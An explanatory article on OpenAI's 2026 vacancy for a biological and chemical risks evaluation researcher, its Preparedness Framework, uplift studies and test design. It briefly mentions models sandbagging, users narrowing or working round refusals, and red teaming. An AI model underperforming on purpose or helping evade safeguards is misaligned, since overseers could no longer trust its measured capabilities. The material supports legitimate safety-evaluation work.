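# OpenAI's March 2026 vacancy for a biological and chemical risks researcher: the duties, the pay and the testing behind it

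## What OpenAI advertised and how it was reported

In March 2026 OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, was recruiting a researcher to study whether its AI models could help people cause biological or chemical harm. The advert, *Researcher, Frontier Biological and Chemical Risks*, was for a post in San Francisco on the Preparedness team, which measures whether the company's models could enable severe harm. The work was mostly designing and maintaining tests. Several news outlets covered the vacancy in the middle of that month, partly because of the pay, which they gave as up to $455,000 a year, and partly because Anthropic, a rival that makes Claude, was advertising for a specialist in chemical weapons and explosives at the same time.

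Some news outlets conflated the two jobs and reported in headlines that both companies were hiring "chemical weapons experts". That was true of Anthropic, but OpenAI's job title referred to "risks", and the company wanted someone who could build tests of AI models. It did not ask for a background in weapons. The difference is easy to miss because the risks are largely those of weapons, but it matters to most of the later arguments about the job.

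### The vocabulary of the adverts

OpenAI and Anthropic both wrote for applicants who already know the field. A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. The models here are large language models, which learn from vast amounts of text and can answer questions, write code and, increasingly, carry out long tasks with little supervision. OpenAI describes models changing from tools that assist people into agents that plan and act in the world in *Researcher, Frontier Cybersecurity Risks*, another vacancy on the same team, and attributes the new risks to that change.

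*Misuse* means that a person deliberately uses a model to do harm. OpenAI treats it separately from misalignment, in which the model itself pursues something its makers did not intend. OpenAI's advert for another job on the team, *Threat Modeler, Preparedness*, lists biology, cyber and attack planning under misuse, and loss of control and self-improvement under alignment. Misuse is hard to police in biology and chemistry because vaccine laboratories and attackers need much the same knowledge. In an advert for a manager to write rules for its models' behaviour, OpenAI asked where the boundary lies between legitimate scientific inquiry and information that could enable misuse. The question concerned requests about chemical synthesis, biological experiments and research on pathogens, which are everyday work for many scientists.

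*CBRN* stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, the usual grouping for weapons that can kill or contaminate on a large scale. A radiological weapon scatters radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. The abbreviation appears in the text of the researcher advert and in the title of another advert, *Abuse Investigator (CBRN)* (2026), which OpenAI posted on 13 March 2026 for a different department, Intelligence & Investigations.

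Whether a model adds to these dangers depends on what a person could do without it. Researchers use the term *uplift* for how much better people do at a task with the model than with other tools, such as web search. If novices with a search engine complete four of the ten stages of a laboratory exercise, and novices who also have a chatbot complete six, the uplift is two stages. A model that recites facts anyone can find in an encyclopaedia might do very well in an exam and still give hardly any uplift, which is one reason test scores in this field are hard to interpret.

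An *evaluation*, or "eval", is a fixed test of a model, with a set of tasks, a way of grading the answers and a score that counts as a warning. To choose the tasks, testers need a *threat model*, which describes who might do harm, by what steps, and at which step an AI model would help. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is its written policy on which dangerous capabilities it tracks and what it must do when a model reaches a set level. With a new model, OpenAI publishes a *system card*, a safety report that includes results from tests like these. The new researcher was to supply material for system cards, so at least some of the work would become public.

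*Safeguards* are measures that stop or catch misuse, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering questions and answers, and banning accounts. Anthropic has described developing one with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the agency that maintains US nuclear warheads. Agency staff spent a year probing Claude in a secure environment for ways to get dangerous help from it, a practice known as red teaming. They then gave the company a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about developing nuclear weapons from harmless ones about nuclear energy or medicine.

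The March vacancy was for work on evaluations, which measure what a model could do for an attacker. Work on safeguards, which are meant to keep attackers from getting that help, is separate, although the two depend on each other.

### From the first posting to the March reports

OpenAI had been recruiting in this area for months before the press took an interest. On 23 September 2025 it posted *Research Lead, Chemical & Biological Risk* (2025), a senior safeguards post. The lead would design and oversee all protections against chemical and biological misuse across OpenAI's products. Even for this post, the company asked mainly for experience with machine learning and with deploying technical safeguards at scale. It listed background knowledge of biosecurity last, as "nice to have".

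Anthropic's advert followed on 13 January 2026. Eight days later, Konrad (2026) compared the two companies in *Why Are Two Of The Biggest AI Startups Hiring Chemical Weapons Experts?*, an article for Upstarts Media, a newsletter about start-ups. A reader had sent in the Anthropic posting, and Konrad looked for similar ones. A LinkedIn search found nothing, and Claude's safeguards blocked the question until Konrad narrowed the search. The comparable job Konrad found was OpenAI's Research Lead. It paid more than the Anthropic job, and Konrad took it to be more senior.

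Konrad noted that AI laboratories already employed former government agents and counter-terrorism experts, as other large technology companies do, and that Google DeepMind had advertised for a biosecurity research scientist more than a year before. Konrad wanted to know why these postings had appeared now, just as both companies were expanding further into health and the life sciences.

By March the news was covering a different OpenAI post, for a researcher on the Preparedness team. The surviving copy of the advert, on a venture capital firm's job board, is undated, so the news reports are the best guide to when the post was open. The BBC ran its story on 17 March, according to Financial News' *Anthropic hires weapons experts to "block AI-powered lethal weapons"* (2026). Semafor's short summary, *Anthropic hires explosives expert to prevent misuse* (2026), came out the same morning and mentioned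 OpenAI in half a sentence, as a rival with "a similar job". The Jerusalem Post, also drawing on the BBC, gave the subject of OpenAI's post, "biological and chemical risks", and the top salary in pounds and dollars.

Cyber Daily's *5 years of experience required* (2026), published on 18 March by an Australian security news site, gives the fullest of these accounts of OpenAI's side. It quotes the advert at length, including the passage on designing tests around realistic threats, and reports that OpenAI would consider only "US persons", which American export rules define as citizens, permanent residents, refugees and people with asylum. Euronews, reporting the same month, also described other openings on the Preparedness team, including the threat modeler's, and got no immediate reply from either company.

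The January and March stories compared the same Anthropic vacancy with two different OpenAI jobs. The January job was to build the protections, and the March job was to measure what the models can do. The OpenAI figures and duties in the two sets of reports therefore refer to different posts.

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI disbanded its Preparedness team in July 2026. OpenAI denies this and says the team still exists, according to Constantin (2026) in *OpenAI preparedness team*.

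### Anthropic's vacancy

Anthropic's *Policy Manager, Chemical Weapons and High Yield Explosives* (2026) describes a job helping to decide how Claude handles sensitive information about chemicals and explosives, and helping to enforce those decisions. The policy manager would design evaluations, write threat models, review users' traffic for violations, work with engineers on automatic detection and respond quickly to dangerous queries. The formal minimum was a bachelor's degree or equivalent experience, but under "you may be a good fit if" Anthropic listed a doctorate in chemistry, chemical engineering or a related field and at least five years in chemical weapons or explosives defence. It also wanted knowledge of how explosives figure in "dirty bombs", which use a conventional charge to spread radioactive material. Experience with a body such as the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical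 Weapons or a national laboratory was an advantage, and Anthropic encouraged people who did not meet every qualification to apply. The salary was $245,000 to $285,000. The January version offered San Francisco or Washington as a base, while another version, Anthropic's *Policy Manager, Chemical Weapons and High Yield Explosives*, lists San Francisco and New York with the same duties. Cyber Daily dated the LinkedIn posting to about a week before its own story, so Anthropic had probably advertised the job again in March.

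### "Risks" and "weapons"

OpenAI's advert contains little about chemistry by comparison. Outside the title, it refers to biology and chemistry only through the abbreviation CBRN, in a list with cyber "and other frontier-risk areas". The words "weapon" and "explosive" do not appear. OpenAI did not require a natural science degree or a set number of years' experience in any field. It wanted research engineers with experience in machine learning, monitoring AI systems, building applications on language models, or another technical area relevant to AI risk. "Risks" was also a standard part of the team's job titles, as its cybersecurity vacancy shows.

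Cyber Daily nevertheless ran the headline "OpenAI, Anthropic looking to hire chemical weapons experts" and gave five years of experience as a requirement, which applied only to Anthropic's job. Konrad's headline in January had also conflated the two companies' jobs. Both articles describe the subject of OpenAI's job correctly in the body text.

Other outlets made a different mistake and reported that OpenAI was hiring explosives experts too, which nothing in its advert supports. Semafor opened with "major AI firms" hiring such experts, and Digital Watch named OpenAI in its headline, *AI safety push sees Anthropic and OpenAI recruit explosives specialists*. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, also has an entry on the story in its public monitor of AI incidents, *Anthropic and OpenAI Hire Weapons Experts to Prevent AI Misuse* (2026).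 An AI system wrote the entry's summary, which describes both companies as recruiting experts in chemical, radiological and biological weapons. The entry classes the episode as an "AI hazard", the monitor's category for events that have done no harm yet but plausibly could.

These reports all correctly explained that the companies were hiring to prevent misuse, and the harm OpenAI had in view does include weapons, since that is what the CBRN grouping is about. But the merged headlines were wrong about the kind of person OpenAI wanted. They described a weapons expert, when OpenAI was advertising for a researcher who knows how to test AI models and would presumably have to get the chemistry and biology from colleagues or outside specialists.

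News of the job adverts came while Anthropic was in open conflict with the US Department of Defense over its refusal to let the military use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for surveillance of Americans. OpenAI had just accepted a defence contract of the sort Anthropic had been expected to sign. Cyber Daily, Semafor and The Jerusalem Post all covered the adverts and the military quarrel in the same article. Readers who saw a headline that month about AI companies seeking weapons experts could easily have concluded that the companies meant to work on weapons. Neither company's advert mentioned military customers. Anthropic's named defence and intelligence organisations, but only as places where a good candidate might have worked.

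## How OpenAI came to test for biological and chemical misuse, 2023 to 2025

OpenAI had been working on tests for biological and chemical misuse for more than two years when the vacancy made the news. Chatbot makers have to think about weapons because they offer the same model to everyone and often cannot tell a biology student from someone planning an attack. In 2023 there was little data on how much a chatbot could help an attacker. By August 2025 OpenAI was treating its best models as dangerous in biology, although it had not shown that they were.

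### The Preparedness team and its first framework

In July 2023, OpenAI joined other leading laboratories in making voluntary safety commitments. That October it announced the Preparedness team, led by Aleksander Madry, as part of its contribution to the UK's AI Safety Summit. The team was to track chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, cyberattacks, persuasion tailored to individuals, and models that copy themselves and adapt without human help. OpenAI also ran a public competition for ideas about catastrophic misuse that it might have overlooked. About 70% of entrants stressed persuasion, which OpenAI later removed from its Preparedness Framework.

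Madry told a US Senate forum on 6 December 2023 that OpenAI was writing a document on how it would identify, track and protect against catastrophic risks. OpenAI published the document twelve days later. "We really need to have science," Madry said in Axios' *OpenAI touts ‘scientific approach’ to measure catastrophic risk* (2023).

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) set four levels for each danger. For CBRN, a model was "low" if it was about as useful as a textbook or a search engine, and "medium" if it made existing experts better able to create a known threat. It was "high" if it let people with basic training, such as an introductory university biology course, create a threat, or if it let an expert develop a new one. It was "critical" if it could help anyone create a known threat, help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one, or carry out the whole process itself through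 connected equipment.

Under the plan, OpenAI would score every model twice, with and without its safeguards. It could release a model only if it scored medium or lower with safeguards, and could develop it further only if it scored high or lower. The Preparedness team would run the tests before, during and after training, and send a monthly report to OpenAI's leaders and board. OpenAI conceded that its levels were "speculative". It also published a mock scorecard to show what the evidence might look like. One hypothetical test compared people who had a GPT model and a search engine with people who had only the search engine, with an X in place of each result.

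### The GPT-4 study

Six weeks later OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) reported a real experiment of that kind. OpenAI recruited 100 people: 50 biologists with doctorates and professional laboratory experience, and 50 students who had taken at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, had only the internet, while the other half also had GPT-4. Everyone did five written tasks, one for each stage of creating a biological threat, from the first idea to release. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote the tasks and marked the answers without knowing who had used the model. Each task concerned a different organism and process, so nobody could learn from them how to make any one weapon.

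The experts who had GPT-4 used a special version without refusals. The students had the ordinary version and spent some of their time trying to get round its refusals, so the two groups are hard to compare.

On a ten-point scale for accuracy, GPT-4 raised the experts' average score by 0.88 and the students' by 0.25. The gains in completeness were 0.82 and 0.41. OpenAI found no clear effect on how inventive the answers were, how long the tasks took or how hard people found them.

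None of these differences was statistically significant. A study that makes many comparisons is likely to find a large difference by chance, so OpenAI applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual threshold for significance by the number of comparisons. For example, five measures, five tasks and two groups would make 50 comparisons, which would lower a 5% threshold to 0.1%. OpenAI added in a footnote that the difference in total accuracy would have been significant if it had looked only at that measure, because it would not have needed the correction.

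OpenAI concluded that GPT-4 gave "at most a mild uplift". That fits the average results, but with about 25 people in each arm, the study could detect only very large effects and could not rule out a moderate one. It also measured only what people could write down in a five-hour session, with no laboratory work, and the model could not browse the web. OpenAI pointed out that information alone does not produce a weapon, and that it had found more dangerous material on the open internet than it expected. Because bioterrorism is nevertheless rare, it thought attackers were more likely to be held back by a lack of laboratory access and expertise.

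In the study, OpenAI also questioned whether the usual standard of statistical proof suits safety tests, an argument that anticipated its later decisions. Significance tests are designed mainly to prevent false alarms, but OpenAI argued that missing a real danger in a safety test could do far more harm than raising a false alarm. The company also admitted that it did not know how much uplift should count as dangerous.

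### The framework of April 2025

On 15 April 2025, OpenAI replaced its first framework with a second version, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which was still in force when the vacancy appeared. It concerns "severe harm", which OpenAI defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that does economic damage running into the hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks three areas of capability: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, which is a model's ability to speed up AI research. To qualify for tracking, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do without frontier AI, and either immediate or impossible to remedy.

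OpenAI cut the four levels to two, saying that "low" and "medium" had played no part in its practical decisions. The two remaining levels for biology and chemistry are as follows.

| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI must do |
|---|---|---|
| High | Give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, defined as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background", so that they can create "known biological or chemical threats" | Protect the model with strong security controls, and have strong safeguards against misuse in place before release |
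| Critical | Either "enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous novel threat vector" or, once connected to tools and equipment, complete "the full engineering and/or synthesis cycle" of a regulated or new biological threat with no human involved | Halt further development until OpenAI has specified safeguards and security controls that would be good enough |

"Counterfactual" assistance is another name for uplift. OpenAI chose the tools available in 2021, the year before ChatGPT came out, as the baseline, so the standard does not loosen as other companies' chatbots improve. Its benchmark for a "highly dangerous" threat was a new agent as bad as those the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention puts in its top class, which are deadly and spread easily.

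These definitions cover less than the 2023 ones. Helping experts with known threats used to count as Medium, and helping an expert develop a new but weaker threat used to count as High. Neither has a level now. A model that could guide a complete beginner in creating a known threat was Critical in 2023 but would be only High under the new wording.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI would consider releasing "high risk" models, having previously ruled out anything above medium. The change was smaller than it sounds, because the old limit applied to a model's score with safeguards in place. OpenAI could already release a model that scored high without safeguards if the safeguards brought its score down to medium. OpenAI made a larger change to how it would judge the safeguards. In 2023 it planned to rerun its capability tests on the protected model. By 2025 it considered that approach flawed,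 with good reason, since a model can refuse every question in a test and still answer a user who knows how to get round refusals. OpenAI now prepares a separate report on the safeguards and how well each one works.

OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological weapons out of the category they had shared with chemical and biological ones and into a "research category". It studies capabilities in this category but sets no High or Critical threshold for them, so no release rule depends on them. It argued that much of the necessary knowledge is classified, that fissile material and specialised equipment are hard to get, and that nobody can fully study the risk outside a classified setting. It still builds safeguards against requests for help with nuclear weapons. Chemistry stayed in a tracked category, but OpenAI gives priority to biological tests because it thinks biological attacks could be worse,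 and it uses the results as indicators for chemistry as well.

OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision. A Safety Advisory Group of senior staff reviews the test results and safeguards and makes a recommendation. Company leaders appoint its members for one-year terms and can act without waiting for its advice. A board committee can review decisions, and the full board can reverse them. This arrangement leaves much of the decision to people who also want to release the product. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch, a project that scrutinises AI companies' safety work, expected neither the advisory group nor the board to stop the leadership from doing what it wanted.

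In the same critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, Stein-Perlman found the High definition unclear because it does not specify what share of novices a model must help. The wording could fit a model that enabled one novice in 10,000 to create a threat as well as a model that enabled all of them. This is a serious gap for anyone designing a test, because an experiment the size of the GPT-4 study would probably not include even one of those rare novices, while a company with hundreds of millions of users might well have some. Stein-Perlman also objected that safeguards need only "sufficiently minimize" the risk, a phrase that does not specify how sure OpenAI has to be that they work.

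Under another disputed clause, OpenAI may lower its own requirements if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that such a release would already have raised the risk to the world, which would limit how much its own precautions could achieve. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets four conditions: OpenAI would first confirm rigorously that the situation had changed, check that an adjustment would not meaningfully add to the overall risk, announce the adjustment publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. Stein-Perlman approved of the clause but did not trust OpenAI to honour the last condition. The reasoning is sound if an attacker can get the same help elsewhere. It is weaker if several companies adopt such clauses, since each could then cite another's release to justify lowering its own standard, and being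 slightly stricter than the least careful company would not guarantee much safety.

In 2025 these were largely voluntary promises that OpenAI could revise. The law now requires some of them. OpenAI's 2026 *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out how the company meets the requirements of several AI laws, including California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act. The framework covers all four kinds of CBRN risk, including nuclear.

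### The first models treated as High

The first models OpenAI released under the new framework were o3 and o4-mini, which work through a problem at length before answering. The Safety Advisory Group decided in April 2025 that neither reached High in any category, as OpenAI reported at their launch.

Two months later, OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) warned that the company expected upcoming models to reach High. Axios' *OpenAI warns models with higher bioweapons risk are imminent* (2025) reported that Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, expected some of o3's successors to do so. It explained that the concern was "novice uplift" rather than the invention of new kinds of weapon.

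OpenAI acknowledged that its assessments rested on "hard-to-test assumptions" about how someone would make a biological weapon, and could not reliably predict misuse. It concluded that it should act early, because it thought it unacceptable to wait for an attack before deciding how much protection was enough. It had already added early versions of the planned safeguards to o3, partly to find out what went wrong in practice.

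ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, was the first model to get the High label. It can browse websites and carry out long tasks for a user. OpenAI stated in its system card that it did "not have definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. On the advisory group's recommendation, OpenAI still treated the model as High and activated the corresponding safeguards. It explained that earlier models had been "on the cusp" and that a series of seemingly minor improvements could together take a model past the threshold. This reasoning addresses a weakness of comparing each model only with the one before, which can let a company cross a threshold without noticing.

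OpenAI's Boaz Barak said it would have been "deeply irresponsible" to release the model without comprehensive protections (Fortune, 2025). In *Risky Business*, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, called the classification a "significant step".

While working out how an attacker might use ChatGPT agent, outside specialists identified a second danger, that the model might help experts create, modify and use known biological threats. OpenAI built protections against this before launch, even though it would not make a model High under OpenAI's 2025 definition.

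GPT-5 followed on 7 August 2025. In the introduction to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI repeated that it lacked definitive evidence and was treating the family's reasoning model as High as a precaution. Later in the document, it said its main reason was to prepare the organisation for future updates that might be more capable, and that the model itself "remains on the cusp". SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, tested the model and found it broadly similar to o3, which OpenAI had placed below High less than four months earlier. The measured difference between the two models was therefore small, but OpenAI had changed how much doubt it would tolerate.

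### "Cannot rule out" as a decision rule

When the evidence about a model's danger is unclear, the company's response depends on which question its testers ask. If they ask whether they have shown that the model is dangerous, the answer is no, and the company releases it without special protections. If they ask whether they have shown that it is not dangerous, the answer is also no, but the company adds the protections. This second approach is usually summed up as "we cannot rule it out".

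The second approach, precaution, makes sense when *p* × *H* is greater than *B*, where *p* is the chance that a model really has the capability, *H* is the harm that safeguards would then prevent, and *B* is the burden of having them. If the harm were a thousand times the burden, a chance above one in a thousand would be enough, far below what a scientist would accept as proof. OpenAI has not published such figures, but its reasoning has the same structure and goes back to the remark about false alarms in the GPT-4 study.

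Tests also can't easily show that a model is not dangerous. OpenAI treats every test result as a lower bound on what a model can do, because a user with better tools or more patience may get more out of it than the testers did. A poor score may only mean that the testers didn't ask in the right way, so it is weaker evidence of what a model knows than a good score is.

The rule has drawbacks. OpenAI's safeguards withhold detailed laboratory instructions from the general public, including people with good reasons to want them. The rule also makes the "High" label less informative. A reader who learns that GPT-5 is "treated as High" might think OpenAI had found that it could help novices make weapons, when the company had found only that it might be close to being able to. And unless its tests improve, a company that must rule out a danger before relaxing its safeguards may never be able to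 relax them.

The framework did not require OpenAI to decide this way. If a model's scores stay below the warning levels, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that the model is not High and recommend nothing further. The group can also use its overall judgement, and in the summer of 2025 it chose to be cautious.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI applied the rule again, to cybersecurity, when it announced that it "cannot rule out" Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. After more testing, it concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, as it explained in *Path to Astra* in September. By contrast, OpenAI had released ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 with the biological question still open.

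The 2025 framework is also much stricter at the Critical level. It calls for safeguards before release at High, but for a halt to development at Critical until OpenAI has worked out what safeguards would be adequate. By August 2026 the company was rewriting the framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

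## What the vacancy asked the researcher to do

The March 2026 vacancy was for someone to build OpenAI's tests for biological and chemical risks, keep them working and report the results to the people who decide on releases. From the summer of 2025, OpenAI treated new models as High when its tests could not determine whether they were, a rule that depends on the quality of the tests.

By September 2026, the web address where OpenAI had advertised the post led only to a general list of jobs. The full text survives on the job boards of two venture capital firms, Omega Venture Partners and Glynn Capital. The two copies are the same except that Glynn Capital's leaves out the pay. The duties match the passages that Cyber Daily quoted on 18 March, but the description of the team differs. Cyber Daily quoted a paragraph about "catastrophic risks" that is missing from both copies but appears in *Researcher,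 Preparedness*, a general OpenAI advert for the same team. OpenAI probably rewrote the introduction at some point without changing the job description.

### What "scientific validity" means here

The main duty was to "own the scientific validity" of the team's capability evaluations, meaning to be responsible for it. A test is valid if it measures what its makers think it measures. That is hard to achieve in this field because testers can't run the obvious experiment of asking novices to make a weapon. They have to use a stand-in, such as written questions about laboratory problems, and a model might do well on it merely because it has memorised the answers.

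As a harmless example of the duties, suppose a company worries that its chatbot could enable novices to build bicycle wheels, and asks a researcher to test whether it could. Building a wheel means threading a few dozen spokes between the hub and the rim, then tightening them until the rim runs straight. Instructions are easy to find, but beginners struggle with the tightening because adjusting one spoke disturbs the others and it takes practice to feel what has gone wrong.

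### From a threat model to a set of questions

OpenAI wanted new tests "grounded in real threat models", so the researcher has to start with a particular person and task. In this example, the person can mend a puncture and owns the tools but has never built a wheel. The task runs from choosing the parts to checking the finished wheel. Free videos already cover threading the spokes well, so a chatbot would add little there. It could help much more when the rim wobbles and the novice needs advice about that particular wheel, which normally comes from an experienced mechanic. The researcher therefore decides to test fault-finding. A quiz on types of spoke would be quicker to write, but a good score would be weak evidence of uplift.

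OpenAI makes a similar distinction for biology and chemistry in its *Frontier Governance Framework*. At the tier that corresponds to High, a model's help resembles a conversation with a specialist and lets a novice troubleshoot successfully. But the examples for the tier below also include troubleshooting "common failure modes". Someone writing a test has to decide which problems are common and which are specialist, with little guidance from the tier descriptions. The researcher would not decide such questions alone, because the Safety Advisory Group, the senior staff who advise on releases, reviews and approves the threat models.

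The next duty was to define "datasets, graders, rubrics, and threshold guidance". For the wheel test, the dataset might be 200 descriptions of faulty wheels. Professional wheelbuilders write them from scratch and keep them off the internet, so no model can have seen them in training. Other mechanics then attempt the questions, and the researcher throws out any they cannot agree on.

The rubric, or marking scheme, gives two points for the correct cause, two for a repair that would work and one for a warning about what the repair might disturb. An answer counts as correct if it earns at least four of the five points. Without the rubric, a fluent answer that gives the wrong spoke as the cause could easily impress a marker.

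The grader applies the rubric and may be a person, a simple program or a second AI model. An AI grader can mark thousands of answers overnight but may favour long, confident ones. The researcher has mechanics mark a sample by hand and checks how often their marks agree with the AI grader's.

How the researcher runs the test matters as much as the questions. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI tests a model at its most capable settings, with the best supporting software available, and in a version that hardly ever refuses, to estimate what a determined attacker could get out of it. A version trained to refuse dangerous questions would score close to zero even if it could otherwise answer them.

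A model might also do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's policy is to find a way of testing that overcomes this or, if it can't, to assume a cautious upper estimate of the model's true score.

### Setting the threshold

Suppose the professionals get 75% of the questions right, and novices with a search engine get 35%. The researcher might recommend 60% as the indicative threshold, the score above which the test counts as evidence that the model has the capability. That is well above the novices' score and not far below the professionals'. OpenAI sets its indicative thresholds in advance, which is sensible because a company that set one after seeing the model's score would be tempted to choose a convenient number.

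The new model then scores 58%. With 200 questions, the usual 95% margin of error is about seven percentage points either way, so the model's true score could be above or below the threshold. Halving the margin would take four times as many questions.

OpenAI wants its tests to have high precision and high recall. Precision is the share of warnings that are right, and recall is the share of capable models that set off a warning. Suppose the bicycle company tests 20 models, five of which can coach a novice through building a wheel. The test flags six models, including four of those five. Its precision is four out of six, or 67%, and its recall is four out of five, or 80%. A lower threshold might catch the fifth capable model, but with more false alarms.

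The bicycle company could work out these figures by putting novices in a workshop and counting the finished wheels. OpenAI can't do the equivalent with weapons, so it can only estimate the precision and recall of its most important tests. This is the main reason someone has to be responsible for "scientific validity". A wrong threshold might go unnoticed until there was an attack.

More expensive studies can partly solve this problem. OpenAI distinguishes "scalable evaluations", which are automated and run on every model its framework covers, from "deep dives", which check the automated results. Deep dives can include interviews with specialists, attempts by experts to get dangerous help from the model, and laboratory studies. In a deep dive on wheels, researchers might put 40 novices in a workshop, give half of them the chatbot, and compare the wheels the two groups make.

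The two kinds of test measure different things. OpenAI notes in its governance framework that some evaluations can help to rule out a capability, but that passing them does not establish that a model has it. For example, a chatbot that cannot diagnose a fault from a clear written description is unlikely to be much use in a workshop, but one that can may still fail there because a novice may not notice or describe the symptom that matters. A poor result helps to rule out a capability only if the testers got the model to perform at its best.

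### Keeping old tests working

The researcher would also maintain existing tests "so they don't stale or silently regress". These are separate problems. A test goes stale when it stops being informative, which can happen because its questions leak onto the internet and into training data, or because models become too good at it. If every new chatbot gets 97% on the wheel test, the test is saturated and can no longer show which of them is more capable. The researcher then has to write harder questions or test a different skill.

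Software engineers say that something has "regressed" when it used to work and a change has broken it. The regression is silent if there is no error message. Suppose some of the wheel questions come with photographs, and an update to the testing software stops the photographs from reaching the model. The next model scores 45% when it should have scored 65%, and the company concludes that it is less capable than the last one and comfortably below the threshold. Most software faults get reported because they cause somebody trouble, but this one makes the model look less dangerous just before a launch, when few people have a reason to question the result. A simple precaution is to rerun an older model with a known score every time anyone changes the test.

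OpenAI's release schedule makes this maintenance more important, because a test built for a single launch would be of limited use. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI said it relied on automated tests, with only occasional deeper studies, because of more frequent releases. Under its governance framework, it also decides every six months whether to update the safety report for its most capable models, and runs lighter tests in between when there is reason to think a model's risks have changed.

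### From a score to a launch

The researcher was to produce material for three kinds of document that bring test results to OpenAI's leaders: "evaluation cards, capability reports, system-card inputs". OpenAI did not define an evaluation card in the advert, but it is presumably a short record of one test, covering what it measures, who wrote the questions, how the answers are marked and what its known weaknesses are. OpenAI wanted the material to be "auditable", so that someone who had not worked on a test could trace a reported score back to the individual answers.

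Under the framework, the Capabilities Report goes to the Safety Advisory Group. It contains the results of all the automated tests on a model and any observations that affect how to read them. For the wheel test, it would include the score of 58%, the threshold of 60%, the seven-point margin and any disagreement between the AI grader and the mechanics. The group can decide whether the model has crossed the capability threshold or ask for a deep dive. A score this close to 60% would be a good reason to run the workshop trial.

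OpenAI publishes a version of the results in its system cards. It may shorten or redact what it publishes to protect safety or its intellectual property, so outsiders generally see less than the group does.

OpenAI wrote that its leaders had to be able to trust this material "during high-stakes launches". For example, the Critical finding for Astra required OpenAI to strengthen the model's safeguards.

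The advert does not give the researcher the power to delay a release, and the phrase "threshold guidance" suggests an advisory role. The advisory group makes a recommendation and OpenAI's leadership decides. Under the 2025 framework, any employee may report a suspected breach of the policy or ask for a summary of a model's test results and the group's recommendation. Very sensitive information may be withheld from these summaries. A researcher who thought the leadership had misread a result could therefore object but would have no formal way to stop the launch.

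### An engineer rather than a chemist

OpenAI asked for experience in machine learning or a related area, an interest in AI safety, the ability to see projects through in a fast-moving setting, and a "red-teaming mindset", meaning the habit of looking for ways to make a system fail. That habit helps someone who builds tests imagine how an attacker would use a model and spot how a model could score well without having the ability being tested. First-hand experience of red teaming, with computers "or otherwise", was an advantage, as were good communication skills and an understanding of how AI affects society.

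OpenAI did not ask for a degree in chemistry or biology or for experience with weapons, whereas Anthropic was looking for a specialist in chemical weapons or explosives. MyJoyOnline, which carried the BBC's report, described OpenAI's job as "a similar position". The jobs overlap, since Anthropic's policy manager would also design evaluations and write threat models. But Anthropic wanted a specialist who could turn their own knowledge of chemicals and explosives into safety requirements, while OpenAI wanted someone to turn specialists' knowledge into tests.

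An engineer in this position needs to work closely with specialists, because someone who knows little biology may not notice that a question tests trivia. In its framework, OpenAI credits "domain experts" with developing its biological evaluations, and it has advertised for "an expert in biological and chemical risks" to lead biosafety red teaming in another part of the company. The researcher advert does not say how many such specialists already worked on the Preparedness team, or how large the team was. OpenAI may have left the science out of the advert because it already had enough scientists, or because it planned to rely on outside ones.

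The vacancy's duties and qualifications match those in the general *Researcher, Preparedness* advert word for word. Another OpenAI vacancy, *Research Engineer, Preparedness (Biology/CBRN)*, has the same lists with small changes of wording, but lacks the paragraph about scientific validity. OpenAI was evidently using a template, so the absence of chemistry is weaker evidence than it looks. A hiring manager could have used the standard text and still preferred candidates who knew some biology.

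The template also makes it hard to judge the scope of the job. Despite the title, the work described includes cybersecurity and other areas, and OpenAI wanted help with "the whole spectrum of AI safety concerns". The vacancy describes a general post in measuring dangerous capabilities, but the researcher would probably have spent most of their time on biology because OpenAI gives biological tests priority.

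### The restriction to US persons

OpenAI limited the post to US persons under two sets of American export rules. The Export Administration Regulations cover goods and know-how with both civilian and military or other sensitive uses, and the International Traffic in Arms Regulations cover military items. Both apply to information as well as objects, so sharing controlled technical data with a foreign colleague in San Francisco can legally count as exporting it, and the employer may then need a government licence. Limiting the job to US persons avoids this problem but excludes anyone working in California on a temporary visa.

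The export rules largely exempt information that is already public, so the restriction suggests that OpenAI expected its testers to see non-public technical material. This might come from specialists who help to write the questions, or from the answers of models that do not refuse requests. The restriction does not mean that the work was classified, since access to classified information requires a security clearance and OpenAI did not mention one.

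OpenAI wrote only that the role "may require" access to controlled material, and the clause is part of its template, so it is not evidence of any particular project. But not every advert for the team includes it. The clause is missing from *Researcher, Frontier Risk Mitigations* and from the advert for the cybersecurity researcher, both of which are for people who build safeguards. For the mitigations post, OpenAI asks instead for a degree in computing or a related field and at least four years of research engineering. The difference may be because people who measure dangerous capabilities see more sensitive material than people who build the defences, or because OpenAI changed its standard wording between adverts.

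## Whether the pay was nearly double Anthropic's

In March 2026 Cyber Daily reported that OpenAI's post paid "almost double" Anthropic's, at up to $455,000 a year against $245,000 to $285,000. The claim is true only if OpenAI's maximum is compared with Anthropic's minimum. OpenAI offered roughly 20% more at the bottom of the range and 60% more at the top. Most of that gap exists because OpenAI's post was a research job and Anthropic's was a policy job. The gap nearly disappears when OpenAI's post is compared with Anthropic's research engineer jobs.

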